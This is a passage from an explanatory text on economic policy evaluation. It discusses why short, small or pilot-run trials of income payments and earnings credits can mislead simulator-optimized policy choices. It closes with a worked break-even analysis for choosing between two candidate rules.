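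Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2010), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, compared boys' wages in treated and control villages, adjusting for age, schooling and local farm wages for men. Boys earned about 6 percent more in treated villages. The researchers calculate that a 1 percent fall in child labour raises the wage by about 1.2 percent. They built this response into their model of school attendance, so simulated wages rise when more children go to school.

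With or without the adjustment, the main model predicted that the payments would raise boys' enrolment by roughly the 5 points measured in the trial. In this model, a peso of school payment affects attendance far more than a peso of wages, so a small rise in wages hardly matters. Another version, fitted to the control villages alone, treated the two kinds of peso as equivalent, and there the same wage rise reduced the predicted effect substantially. An accurate prediction therefore requires correctly modelling how people respond to a price change as well as measuring the change itself.

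The measured rise was 6 percent, about a quarter of the 25 percent that Todd and Wolpin assumed when they tested their model. This suggests that the loss from market feedback was smaller than in their test. But the estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 12 percent.

Attanasio and colleagues allowed for the same wage response when they simulated moving the payments to secondary school. In the simulation, this change nearly doubled the effect on enrolment at the same cost. Their forecast is more credible than one that ignores wages, but it relies on wages responding at the same rate when a different schedule takes more teenagers out of work, which the trial did not test.

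A trial that randomizes a moderate number of areas may be too small to measure the national effect precisely, but it can narrow the range of the one or two price responses that matter most. The team can then rerun the optimizer across that range to check whether the same rule still performs best. This is often the most practical approach for an optimized rule.

### Effects that treated and control areas share

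Comparing areas can't reveal an effect that reaches all of them equally. Suppose a trial covers a tenth of the country and lowers wages everywhere by half a percent, because firms compete in a national market. Wages fall just as much in the control areas, so the difference between the groups is zero. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers note that macroeconomists call this the "missing intercept problem".

If people save less because they have a guaranteed income, interest rates may rise across the whole country, and a comparison between treated and control areas would miss the change. Donors funded the Kenyan payments, which came to less than 0.1 percent of national GDP, so the trial could not show how taxpayers or the central bank would react to a national programme. A government could tax the treated areas to fund their own payments, but few communities would agree to take part.

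Migration is harder to judge. Few Kenyan households moved during the study, and the cash did not affect how many moved. But those payments ended within months, while a permanent credit in one region could attract workers from elsewhere and push local wages down. That wouldn't happen if the whole country had the credit. Using larger areas reduces this problem, but a country has fewer of them to include in a trial.

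A basic income trial that pays scattered individuals doesn't test a universal payment, which changes the whole community. Someone who wants to cut their hours may find it easier if co-workers want the same, and a shop gains little if only one customer has more to spend. Researchers can instead randomize whole communities, as in Kenya's long-term basic income study, where everyone in a treated village lives alongside others who receive the payment. Such a trial can test the effects of a payment that is universal within a village, but not what happens when the same villagers also pay for it.

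## Expectations, temporary payments and learning to use the rule

Villagers in Kenya's long-term basic income study were promised 12 years of payments, while participants in most other trials know that their money will stop after two or three. How long people expect payments to last can affect how they work, save and invest, and enrolling more people or towns doesn't change that expectation. People also react to a rule before it starts and get better at using it with practice.

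### Three years of payments and forty

Suppose a trial pays someone $12,000 a year for three years. A person who plans 40 years ahead could save most of the money and spread it evenly over that time, which at 3 percent interest would provide about $1,470 a year. A permanent payment would provide $12,000 a year, about eight times as much, so it should have a much larger effect on how much that person works.

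Metcalf (1971), in *Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments*, worked out this argument while the first American income trials were running. Count time in periods as long as the trial, and let people plan over $N$ periods at an interest rate of $r$ per period. The income effect of a permanent payment is then $1+R$ times the effect of the temporary one, where

$$R=\frac{1-(1+r)^{1-N}}{r}.$$

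For a three-year trial, Metcalf's figures give these multipliers:

| Annual interest rate | People plan 6 years ahead | 15 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

By contrast, a short trial overstates the substitution effect. If the trial lowers the reward for work for only three years, people give up less income than usual by taking time off during those years, so anyone who wants a long break has a reason to take it before the trial ends. Burtless calls this "a sale on leisure". Under a permanent rule, time off costs the same next year as this year, so nobody needs to hurry. Metcalf points out that the trial at least gives an upper limit on the response.

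Under a negative income tax, the income and substitution effects both reduce work, so the trial's errors in measuring them partly cancel. Where an earnings credit grows with earnings, the errors add up because the trial understates the fall in work from the income effect and overstates the rise from the substitution effect. People have a reason to take extra shifts while the bonus lasts. Even a perfectly run two-year trial of Rule B could therefore exaggerate the permanent gain in employment.

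Lottery winners give a rough idea of the size of the first error, since they can spread their winnings over the rest of their lives. The American winners mentioned earlier earned $2.34 less a year for every $100 they won. At 3 percent interest, $100 spread over 40 years provides $4.33 a year, so winners gave up about 54 cents of earnings for each dollar of yearly income. Participants in the three-year OpenResearch trial gave up 16 cents. Multiplying 16 cents by 3.8, Metcalf's figure for 10 percent interest and a 30-year horizon, gives 61 cents.

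Lottery winners may differ from trial participants in many ways, but the gap matters for policy. In the earlier example of choosing the best credit, a response of 54 cents would raise the cost of an extra dollar of credit from $1.07 to about $1.22. The government valued even the first dollar at $1.20, so the best credit would be zero.

Real people don't plan as neatly as the people in Metcalf's model. Metcalf and Cain (1972), in *Interpreting the Results of Short-Duration Income-Maintenance Experiments*, note that a family's main earner may be unwilling to give up seniority for three years of payments, and that an employer won't redesign shifts for a few participants. These obstacles shrink both the income and substitution responses in a short trial. The trial therefore understates the income effect even more, but may overstate the substitution effect less than the model implies.

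Participants' spending is a partial check on how far ahead they plan. Someone who spread the $12,000 perfectly would use only about $1,470 of it each year, counting the value of any extra time off, and save the rest. If participants spend nearly all of it, they probably aren't planning 40 years ahead, and the team should use a smaller multiplier. Large purchases are harder to interpret, because buying a car, for example, is partly a way of saving.

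### Three years or five in Seattle and Denver

A more direct approach is to promise people different lengths of time. In the Seattle-Denver trial, 71 percent of families were on three-year plans, 25 percent on five-year plans and 4 percent on 20-year plans. Burtless reports these reductions in hours worked:

| | Three-year plans, second year | Five-year plans, largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 7% | 13%, in years three and four |
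| Wives | 14% | 27%, in years four and five |
| Single mothers | 13% | 32%, in year five |

Part of the difference is that people were slow to adjust. Philip Robins and Richard West estimated that husbands took 2.4 years to reach 90 percent of their full response, wives 3.6 years and single mothers 4.5 years. A three-year trial would end before most women had finished adjusting. But husbands and wives on five-year plans also cut their work more than those on three-year plans did at the same point in the trial, such as two years in. People on three-year plans reacted more strongly to the tax rate, as Metcalf's theory predicts.

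The overall gap was suspiciously large, though, because two more years shouldn't double the response. They raise the spread-out value of a $12,000 payment from $1,470 to $2,380 a year, but they also make it less urgent to take time off while leisure is temporarily cheaper.

*Are There Treatment Duration Differences in the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Stephens, 2007) found a likely reason. About 60 percent of the households were also part of a job-training experiment, and the original analysis made strong assumptions about how training affected their work. When Stephens relaxed those assumptions, the gap between three- and five-year plans fell by more than half for men, losing statistical significance, and almost disappeared for women.

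*What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) also reports that the official analysis left out every family that quit during the first three years. This removed all the dropouts from the three-year group but only some from the five-year group, which makes the two groups harder to compare, as does the failed randomization in Seattle. Promising payments for longer may well produce larger responses, but the Seattle and Denver experiments provide only weak evidence of this.

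Three and five years were probably too similar anyway. Metcalf and Cain suggested using plans of different lengths to estimate how heavily people discount the future. The table shows how many times as much the longer promise is worth at each discount rate:

| Discount rate | Five years compared with three | Twelve years compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.6 times | 5.2 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
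| 20% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |

If the income effect is proportional to the value of the promise, a team could hardly tell these discount rates apart with the first pair of plans but would have a much better chance with the second.

The payments also seem to have had effects long after they ended. Price and Song (2017), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, followed the families for four decades and found that treated adults earned about $1,800 a year less after the trial. If people had only moved their time off into the trial years, they should have worked more afterwards.

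### Twelve years, two years or all at once

The Kenyan study compares promises that differ much more. For *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (2023), Banerjee, Faye and colleagues randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. GiveDirectly, which made the Kenyan cash transfers described in the previous section, also made these payments. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.

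| Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|
| 44 | $0.75 a day, in monthly instalments for 12 years |
| 80 | The same monthly amount for two years |
| 71 | About $500 in two instalments, two months apart |
| 100 | None |

The researchers surveyed the villages in late 2019 and early 2020, when recipients in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only the 12-year group expected to receive much more.

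In the 12-year villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 percent, and their net revenue nearly doubled. The lump sums had similar or larger effects. The two-year payments had noticeably smaller effects on business, but their recipients bought more household goods than the 12-year group did. People in all three groups worked about as much as before, but moved from wage jobs towards self-employment.

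Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a business needs a large investment before it earns anything. In one simulation, starting a business costs $2,900, adjusted for Kenyan prices. Recipients of the lump sum can pay at once, and people with 12 years of payments save up for it. People with two years of payments don't, because the payments would end soon after they had saved enough. When the cost is halved, all three groups invest immediately.

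If this explanation is right, no multiplier like Metcalf's can turn a two-year result into a 12-year one, because the longer promise leads people to make investments they would not otherwise make. A government that tested a permanent income for two years could miss much of the effect on business.

A longer promise isn't always more effective, however. At 8 percent interest, the 12-year payments are worth about four times as much as the lump sum. Yet OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reports that lump-sum recipients opened more businesses and earned more from them. Banerjee and colleagues couldn't distinguish most differences between those two groups from chance, and hadn't expected the study to be large enough to compare payment types precisely.

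### Whether people believe a long promise

A trial arm that promises 12 years of payments tests a 12-year policy only if participants believe the money will keep coming. In Kenya, the 12-year and two-year recipients had received the same monthly payments by the time of the survey, so any difference in their behaviour, apart from chance, must have come from what they expected. People in the 12-year group put significantly more into local savings clubs, which suggests many of them believed the promise.

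Their borrowing gives less support. Someone certain of ten more years of income might want to borrow against it, but household borrowing didn't rise in the 12-year villages. Households may have doubted that the payments would continue, or had nowhere to borrow. Only 13 percent of households in the study had a bank account, and a lender may not accept a charity's promise as security.

Partway through the Denver trial, its organizers told about 150 families that they would receive payments for 20 years. They did not keep the promise, according to Price and Song (2025), in *Online Appendix for "The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance"*. Earlier research had found few significant differences between these families and the others. With so few families, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The families may also have doubted the promise, or the timing may have mattered, since Metcalf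 and Cain had warned that extending a trial halfway through would not have the same effect as announcing its full length at the start.

Even moderate doubt makes a long promise much less valuable. Suppose participants think there is a 10 percent chance each year that the payments will stop for good. At 3 percent interest, a 20-year promise is then worth only about as much as a certain promise of seven years. A team that interpreted participants' behavior as a response to 20 years of guaranteed income would underestimate the effect of a policy that people trusted.

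Metcalf noted that families in a short trial may also make the opposite mistake and expect the government to adopt the policy before the trial ends. Their behavior would then be closer to what it would be under a permanent rule. The team should ask participants at the start, and again each year, how long they expect the payments to last. It can then give the simulated participants the same beliefs. Putting all the money into a legally protected fund at the start would make a promise of long-term payments more credible, but it wouldn't show how much people would trust an ordinary law that the next government could repeal.

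### Acting before the rule starts

In its 2009 Budget, the UK government announced that it would raise the tax rate on income above £150,000 from 40 to 50 percent in April 2010. The advance notice let high earners move at least £16 billion of income into the 2009–10 tax year to pay the lower rate, according to *The additional rate of income tax*, a note by the Office for Budget Responsibility. This estimate comes from HMRC, the tax authority, which put the one-off cost to the government at about £1 billion. The official costing from March 2010 had not allowed for people moving income in this way.

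This behavior, called "forestalling", distorts comparisons between the years before and after a change. OBR's *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts* explains that the shift raised the tax due for 2009–10 and lowered it for the next two years. When the government announced a cut to 45 percent from April 2013, high earners instead delayed income until the lower rate applied.

George Osborne, the finance minister who had cut the rate, later pointed to an £8 billion rise in revenue from these taxpayers in 2013–14. The rise was real, but Full Fact's *Did cutting the 50p rate of tax raise £8 billion?* concluded that it did not measure how much the cut had raised, because delayed income had made receipts artificially low one year and artificially high the next.

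Calibrating a simulator to such data can produce large errors. Suppose high earners make £100 billion a year, and a tax rise from 40 to 50 percent changes only the timing of that income. If they bring £16 billion forward by a year to avoid the higher rate, their taxable income will fall from £116 billion in the year before the rise to £84 billion in the year after, or by 28 percent. The share they keep of each extra pound falls by 17 percent, so a simple calculation gives an elasticity of about 1.7 when the true long-run value is zero. An optimizer that used this elasticity would set the top tax rate far too low.

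Better data don't remove all the uncertainty. OBR's *Effect of the additional rate of income tax on receipts* describes how HMRC cut its estimate of the tax's underlying yield for 2012–13 from £2.6 billion to £0.6 billion after concluding that people had responded more strongly than the government assumed. Forestalling still made the size of that response hard to estimate.

A trial without advance notice can't show forestalling, because participants learn about the rule only when it starts to apply to them. Many simulators also leave it out, because they score a rule only after behaviour has settled and skip the months between its announcement and its start. This omission is especially serious when the optimizer can change taxes often, as it could in the original *AI Economist*, because real taxpayers who expected a change every year would have a reason to move income every year.

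Advance notice can affect how people respond to benefit changes too. If a government announces that Rule B will start in January, some people may put off taking a job in November, much as some new welfare recipients in Vancouver stayed on welfare to qualify for a supplement.

### Learning to use the rule

Some ways of exploiting a rule work only over several years. For example, the Paycheck Plus schedule pays $2,000 to someone who earns $18,000 and nothing to someone who earns $30,000. If a self-employed decorator who usually earns $30,000 a year delays some invoices so that her income alternates between $18,000 and $42,000, she gets $2,000 every other year without changing her work or her average earnings.

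She may not do this in the first year, because she has to understand the schedule, notice that the timing matters and arrange her invoices accordingly. Her accountant may suggest it after seeing another client do it, and software companies may eventually automate it. A one-year trial gives people little time to learn and no chance to repeat the cycle. The decorator may also respond to the trial being temporary by lowering her income for that one year and collecting the delayed payments once it is over. The trial would then measure some retiming, but not how much would happen every year under a permanent rule.

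An optimizer can end up choosing a policy that relies on people not doing any of this. If simulated people live for only one tax year, they can't move income into another, so the optimizer can withdraw a credit steeply without retiming adding to its cost. Suppose 100,000 people earn $30,000 a year, and a fifth of them learn the decorator's trick. The credit then costs an extra $1,000 a year for each of these 20,000 people, who were supposed to receive nothing. That adds $20 million a year to the cost of the credit, compared with zero in the simulation.

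Longer simulated lives help if people can also plan across tax periods. In the first version of *The AI Economist*, some simulated workers learned to alternate high and low incomes to reduce their average tax. A team can test Rule B by simulating workers who live under the credit for one, five and 20 years and can delay part of their income. If a simpler rule wins in the longer runs, Rule B's lead depended on the short horizon. This test won't reveal tricks that the simulator doesn't allow, such as setting up a company or paying a relative.

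### Building time into a trial

A long guaranteed arm provides the best test of how people plan around a lasting rule. The team can learn from it early, since differences between the Kenyan groups appeared within about two years, but must keep paying for the full term. A credit of $2,000 a year for 2,350 people costs about $9 million over two years and $56 million over 12. If the simulator predicts that the long promise adds only 1 percentage point to employment, detecting that difference would take about 37,700 people per arm.

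To measure anticipation, the team can tell a random half of the participants today that their credit will start in 18 months and tell the rest only on the day it starts. Any difference between the groups before that day is the effect of advance notice. For a tax rise, the team would need the legal power to impose the future rate on a random group. Even then, the trial might include very few people who can choose when they receive their income, such as business owners who pay themselves dividends.

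A trial should run for several tax years to detect retiming, and the team should also collect records for the years before and after it. Adding up each person's income over those years helps to separate moving income from earning less. In the British example, £116 billion and £84 billion add up to £200 billion, the same as two ordinary years. The yearly figures are still useful for spotting people who alternate between high and low incomes. Even a five-year trial may understate how much people would exploit a national rule, because accountants and software companies have little reason to design a product for a few thousand participants.

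Permanent programmes avoid some of these problems. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. People have had decades to get used to it and can reasonably expect it to continue, although the amount varies. The study mentioned earlier found essentially no effect on employment, which is evidence against the idea that a lasting payment makes many people stop working.

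Alaska's dividend is weaker evidence about a large payment. For someone with an income of $30,000, a dividend of $1,500 adds 5 percent. With OpenResearch's elasticity of −0.18, that would lower employment by 0.9 percent, or about half a percentage point if 60 percent of adults work. Researchers would struggle to detect such a small change by comparing Alaska with other states, and they have no untreated group within Alaska because nearly everyone gets the money. Spending from the dividend may also create jobs that hide a small fall in people's willingness to work. Like any fixed payment, the dividend provides no evidence about how people would respond to Rule B's withdrawal rate or learn to get around it.

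## What changes when an ordinary administration runs the policy

A new credit may reach far fewer people when an ordinary administration runs it than it did in a pilot whose staff chased missing forms and answered every question. Its effect can then shrink even if wages, prices and the way people respond to money stay the same. Alaska pays its dividend to nearly every resident, but it has had over four decades of practice and the rule is simple.

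### The same contract under two employers

In Kenya, researchers measured this loss directly by randomizing who ran the programme. Hiring extra primary-school teachers on short contracts had raised pupils' scores in earlier trials, and the government wanted to adopt the policy. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in 192 schools across all eight provinces. A third of the schools could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, a third could do so through the government, and a third got no extra teacher. Both employers offered the same contracts.

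| | World Vision | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that hired a teacher at some point | 86% | 88% |
| Average months with a teacher, out of 17 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| The same, adjusted for scores before the trial | +0.18 | +0.02 |

Bold and colleagues conclude that the contracts worked under the charity and had no effect under the government, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The gap appears only after adjusting for starting scores, which happened to be higher in the government's schools. Adjusting for a chance difference is reasonable, but the adjusted gap of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.10.

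The government paid its teachers later and checked on them less often. Four months into the trial, it also hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues suggest that teachers in the government's part of the trial stopped believing that their jobs depended on their performance. The 18,000 did get permanent jobs the following year. A pilot with a few dozen teachers would hardly have provoked the union, so a government that tests a policy on a small scale may not learn how organized opposition will change it.

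### Loan officers in Bangladesh

Staff can also follow their instructions and still miss the people the policy was meant to help. In northern Bangladesh, many families run short of food before the main harvest. A programme called No Lean Season offered them an interest-free loan of about $12, enough for one person to travel elsewhere to look for work. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary draft, compares randomized tests of the programme as it grew. Without a loan, about 35 percent of families sent someone away to work.

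| Year | Size of the programme | Rise in the share of families that sent a migrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 households | About 22 points |
| 2014 | 5,764 households | 25 to 40 points |
| 2017 | 158,014 eligible households | 4 points |
| 2018 | 143,721 eligible households | 12 points |

The last two figures cover only the districts where the pilots took place. In neighbouring districts with similar families, the loans had no clear effect in 2018.

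A local lender ran the larger programme. In 2017, most of its loan officers had a target for the number of loans, and lending nearly stopped once they had reached the planned total of 40,000. The lender dropped the targets in 2018, but officers who made too few loans were still likely to lose their jobs. The easiest customers to find were people who already planned to travel, and lending to them counted as a success for the officer but didn't create any new migration.

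After the 2018 season, only about half of the families who should have received an offer remembered one, and families with a history of migration were more likely to remember. The lender's own records showed no problem, because about 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and migrated, the same as in the 2008 pilot. Only a comparison with the control group showed that many of these households would have migrated anyway.

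Mitchell and colleagues estimate that families who would travel only with a loan got about half as much attention as families who would take the loan but travel regardless. They get this estimate by solving five equations with five unknowns, which shows that the explanation is possible but doesn't really test it. They did test some other explanations. Untreated villages surrounded by treated ones sent slightly more migrants than other untreated villages, so migrants probably weren't crowding one another out of jobs. Changes in the measured characteristics of households explained only about 4 percent of the decline since 2008. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* reports that the charity ended No Lean Season after the disappointing 2017 trial and a problem with its local partner.

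The same thing could easily happen with an earnings credit. Suppose that of 100 adults, 60 would work anyway, 4 would work only because of Rule B, and 36 would not work in either case. The agency rewards its staff for each claim, so they help all 60 existing workers but reach only half of the other 40, and two people take jobs instead of four. All 62 workers claim the credit, so the agency can truthfully report that everyone entitled to it received it, although the employment gain has halved. A team therefore has to count claims and also ask people without jobs whether they know about the credit.

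### Places that volunteer first

A pilot's location can make its results misleading even when delivery hardly varies. Opower, an American company, mails households a letter that compares their energy use with their neighbours' and suggests ways to save. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested whether early trials of these letters predicted the results of later ones, using 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households.

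The first ten trials cut electricity use by an average of 1.7 percent. After adjusting for differences between the households, Allcott predicted savings of roughly 1.7 or 1.9 percent at the next 101 sites, depending on the method. The actual average was 1.26 percent. A nationwide forecast based on the early sites would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas tended to adopt the letters first, and their customers also responded more. Many utilities started with heavy users, who had more to save, and added other customers later. These decisions made business sense, but they made the first ten sites a poor guide to the rest. Running more trials in similar places would have increased confidence in the wrong estimate.

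Selecting sites at random would have made the predictions much more accurate. The effects at individual sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so a prediction from ten randomly chosen sites would typically have missed the average by about 0.14 points. The actual predictions missed by 0.41 and 0.66 points. But organizers often can't choose sites this way. Allcott notes that when researchers approached 200 American job-training sites about a national evaluation, only 16 agreed to take part. A government testing its own credit may be able to avoid this problem by ordering its offices to participate.

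### Published results and weaker versions

A simulator's assumptions about delivery may also come from studies that happened to find large effects. A team might assume, for example, that a well-written letter will persuade most people to claim a credit. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published trials of "nudges" (reminders, simpler letters and other small changes that don't involve money) with 126 trials run by two American government units.

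| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 26 | 126 |
| Average rise in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Typical number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

Selective publication accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that researchers and journals were ten times less likely to publish a trial if it found nothing significant. Small trials make this worse, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance in them. Without this selection, the average effect in the journals would have been about 3.9 points.

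Most of the rest seems to come from differences in the nudges. Academic researchers more often used personal contact or changed how choices were presented, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails. But the 3.9-point estimate has a standard error of 1.9, so the split between the two causes is uncertain. The government trials also did not repeat the academic ones.

If 65 percent of the people entitled under Rule B claim, a letter with the average published effect would raise the figure to about 74 percent, but one with the average effect in the government trials would raise it only to about 66. The letter may still be worth sending, since it costs almost nothing, but it does not justify assuming in the simulator that everyone entitled will claim. DellaVigna and Linos found that people who worked on nudges professionally expected an average effect of 1.95 points in the government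 trials, while academics expected 4.0, so a team choosing delivery assumptions should probably ask the people who will send the letters.

### What optimized rules assume about people and offices

Simulated people usually claim everything they are entitled to and know exactly how much they will lose by earning more. The simulated tax office makes no mistakes. An optimizer can therefore make a rule more complex without making it perform worse in the simulation.

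Actual claiming can fall far short of this. In the Atlanta trial of Paycheck Plus, fewer than half of the eligible people in the treated group received a bonus. A credit paid automatically through tax returns might reach more of them, but only if they file. Landry points to research showing that conditions on American benefits stop some eligible people from getting help and raise administrative costs. He adds that cash pilots provide little evidence about how a new payment would fit with existing benefits. For Rule B, for instance, officials would have to decide whether the credit counts as income when they calculate housing support.

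People may also misunderstand a rule that they do claim under. Suppose two versions of a credit both pay $2,000 to someone earning $18,000 and nothing to someone earning $30,000. The plain version shrinks at a steady rate, while an optimizer has adjusted the other version band by band:

| Annual earnings | Credit lost per extra $1,000 earned, plain version | Credit lost per extra $1,000 earned, optimized version |
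|---|---|---|
| $18,000 to $21,000 | $167 | $50 |
| $21,000 to $24,000 | $167 | $300 |
| $24,000 to $27,000 | $167 | $50 |
| $27,000 to $30,000 | $167 | $267 |

The optimizer might select the uneven version because simulated workers in the first and third bands respond strongly to what they keep, while those in the other bands barely respond. But if real people know only that the credit disappears somewhere around $30,000, they may behave as if it shrank steadily. They would then work about as much under either version, and the uneven one would lose its simulated advantage.

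A team can check for this before the trial by having some simulated people mistakenly believe they face the steady rate, then rerunning the optimizer. During the trial, it can ask participants how much credit they would lose if they earned another $1,000. The short formula's success in the common-pool game gives some reason to try a simpler rule, although players in that game didn't have to fill in a tax return.

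Rules that depend on many personal details create more chances for mistakes. If an office records each detail correctly 97 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will have everything right for 91 percent of people under a rule that uses three details. With ten details, that falls to 74 percent. Some errors will be harmless, but others will lead the office to demand money back from people who have already spent it. The simulator should include an error rate and the cost of correcting mistakes, so that the optimizer adds a tenth detail only if the benefit outweighs the harm from extra errors and the cost of correcting them.

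### Letting the agency run the trial

The most direct remedy is for the agency that would run Rule B nationally to run it in the trial too, with its usual staff and letters. Researchers would choose participants and measure results but leave delivery alone. In Bangladesh, Mitchell and colleagues kept the survey team strictly separate from the lender. As a result, they could not match families' survey answers to the lender's records. A team can avoid this problem by agreeing on a shared identification number before the trial starts.

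The offices also need a realistic workload. In Bangladesh, the number of eligible households per branch rose more than tenfold when the programme expanded, so officers had to choose whom to visit. An office that handles 50 Rule B claims can give each one plenty of attention, but the same office might receive 5,000 under a national policy. Some randomly chosen offices should therefore offer the credit to everyone eligible in their area, although a trial that assigns whole areas needs many more participants.

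Delivery problems are easier to detect than changes in employment. If the agency gets 80 percent of entitled people to claim, instead of the 90 percent that the team forecast with specialist help, a trial with about 200 entitled people per arm has a good chance of detecting the difference. It would need more people if those at the same office have similar outcomes. The trial should also check a sample of payments for mistakes and record how long people wait for their money. Comparing Rule B with a simpler rule run by the same offices would show whether its extra complexity leads to more errors or fewer claims.

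### List's proposal and what it costs

The economist John List recommends planning for these problems from the first trial. Researchers often test a programme under favourable conditions first and consider expansion later. In *Optimally generate policy-based evidence before scaling* (2024), List proposes using the original study to test whether the programme can scale. An ordinary trial compares option A, such as current policy, with option B, the new programme at its best. List adds "option C", a version that could work at full scale. According to VoxDev, a website on development economics, the simplest design tests this version alongside the best-case one.

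In *Will It Scale?* (2024), List and Omar Al-Ubaydli advise researchers to imagine the full-size programme first and work backwards to the trial. They describe a smart thermostat that was designed to save energy but didn't once it went on general sale, because most customers undid its power-saving settings. The engineers could have discovered this earlier by also testing the settings that customers chose. An optimized credit has a similar weakness if its simulated gain depends on people using it as they do in the simulation.

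The proposal makes sense for Rule B, but each extra version leaves fewer participants for the others. Suppose the team has 4,700 participants. With two arms of 2,350, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point gain in employment. Now suppose it uses four arms: current policy, Rule B with specialist help, Rule B run by the agency, and a simpler rule run by the agency. Each arm has only 1,175 people, and the chance of detecting the same gain in any one comparison with current policy falls to about 51 percent. Doubling the sample would bring the chance back to 80 percent, but the trial could still easily miss a difference of a point or two between the two ways of running Rule B.

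The largest gain in the Kenyan trial, 0.4 standard deviations, came from combining higher pay with training for the parents and staff who oversaw the teacher, but only 16 schools had both. Bold and colleagues warn that their comparisons between contract types have limited statistical power.

Al-Ubaydli and List accept in *Evidence-Based Interventions Need to Consider Scale-Up From the Start* (2024) that their approach may require more time, effort and money at the beginning. Generating versions of an intervention to test is getting easier. In *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, Fatchen, List and Pagnotta use AI to suggest versions for early education. But every version in the trial still needs its own participants, so a longer list of ideas makes it more important to choose only a few.

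If the budget allows only one version of Rule B, the team should normally test the one the agency runs, since that is what the government would adopt. But a disappointing result could then mean either that people don't respond to the credit or that they never properly received it. The Kenyan researchers could tell the difference because they had also tested the charity's version. Without that comparison, the team would have to rely on records of who knew about the credit, claimed it and received the right amount. Those records could show that delivery had failed, but not how people would have responded if it had worked.

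## Deciding whether to adopt a rule that passed or failed its trial

Suppose the agency runs the trial of Rule B itself and delivers the credit properly. Employment, hours and earnings are all within the ranges the team registered, and the results support the $200 per adult that the simulator attributed to direct response. Rule B has passed by any ordinary standard, but the trial tested only that $200 of the $600 gain for which the optimizer chose the rule.

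### How the better rule can lose

Suppose the trial also had an arm for Rule A, a simpler credit. Its simulated gain is only $400, but $300 of that comes from direct response, which the trial confirms as well. The actual gains then depend on how much of the untested part is real:

| Gain per adult a year | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response, confirmed by the trial | $300 | $200 |
| Untested part, according to the simulator | $100 | $400 |
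| Total if all of the untested part is real | $400 | $600 |
| Total if half of it is real | $350 | $400 |
| Total if a quarter of it is real | $325 | $300 |
| Total if none of it is real | $300 | $200 |
| Total if the untested channels do harm worth half the predicted gain | $250 | $0 |

The optimizer compares $600 with $400 and picks Rule B. If only a quarter of the untested part is real, Rule A is better by $25 a year, even though Rule B scored higher in the simulator and passed its trial.

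To find the point at which the two rules are equally good, let $T$ be a rule's tested gain, $U$ its untested gain in the simulator, and $s$ the share of the untested gain that is real. Rule B is better if

$$T_B+s\,U_B>T_A+s\,U_A,$$

and, since Rule B has the larger untested part, this means

$$s>\frac{T_A-T_B}{U_B-U_A}=\frac{300-200}{400-100}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

The break-even share is one third, so the government should prefer Rule B only if it expects more than a third of the untested gain to be real.

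The government could also keep current policy. Rule B does harm if $s$ is below −0.5, while Rule A does harm only if $s$ is below −3. Negative values are possible because market feedback can turn a gain into a loss, as in the Canadian simulation.

Using the same share for both rules is generous to Rule B. The optimizer picked it from many candidates largely because of its untested part, so the simulator has probably overrated that part more than Rule A's. With separate shares, Rule B is better if

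$$s_B>\frac14+\frac{s_A}{4}.$$

For Rule B to match Rule A, half of Rule B's untested gain must be real if all of Rule A's is, but only a quarter if none of Rule A's is.

Chance errors in the trial also make the break-even share uncertain. Suppose the measured difference of $100 between the two arms has a standard error of $40. The 95 percent range for the difference runs from about $22 to $178, so the break-even share could be from 7 to 59 percent. A team that has tested only Rule B knows even less, because its $300 figure for Rule A is also a simulator estimate.

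### From the break-even share to a decision

A team can work through the decision in this order:

1. Rerun the simulator for both rules with each untested channel switched off.
2. Compute the break-even share.
3. Compare it with evidence from outside the simulator.
4. If the forecast of the direct response was wrong, recalibrate the simulator and search again.
5. Test any new rule on new participants.
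6. Expand the chosen rule in stages.

The outside evidence differs from channel to channel, so the team should judge each one separately. In this example, the team thinks that a fifth of the market feedback is real, half of the anticipation and 60 percent of the delivery:

| Channel | Rule A, simulated | Rule B, simulated | Share the team counts | Rule A, counted | Rule B, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
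| Direct response | $300 | $200 | 100% | $300 | $200 |
| Market feedback | $50 | $250 | 20% | $10 | $50 |
| Anticipation | $20 | $100 | 50% | $10 | $50 |
| Delivery | $30 | $50 | 60% | $18 | $30 |
| Total | $400 | $600 | | $338 | $330 |

The two rules are almost equal. But if the team keeps its other judgments and varies only the share of simulated market feedback it assumes is real, Rule B is better whenever that share is above 24 percent. The team can therefore design its next study to test whether the share is above that threshold.

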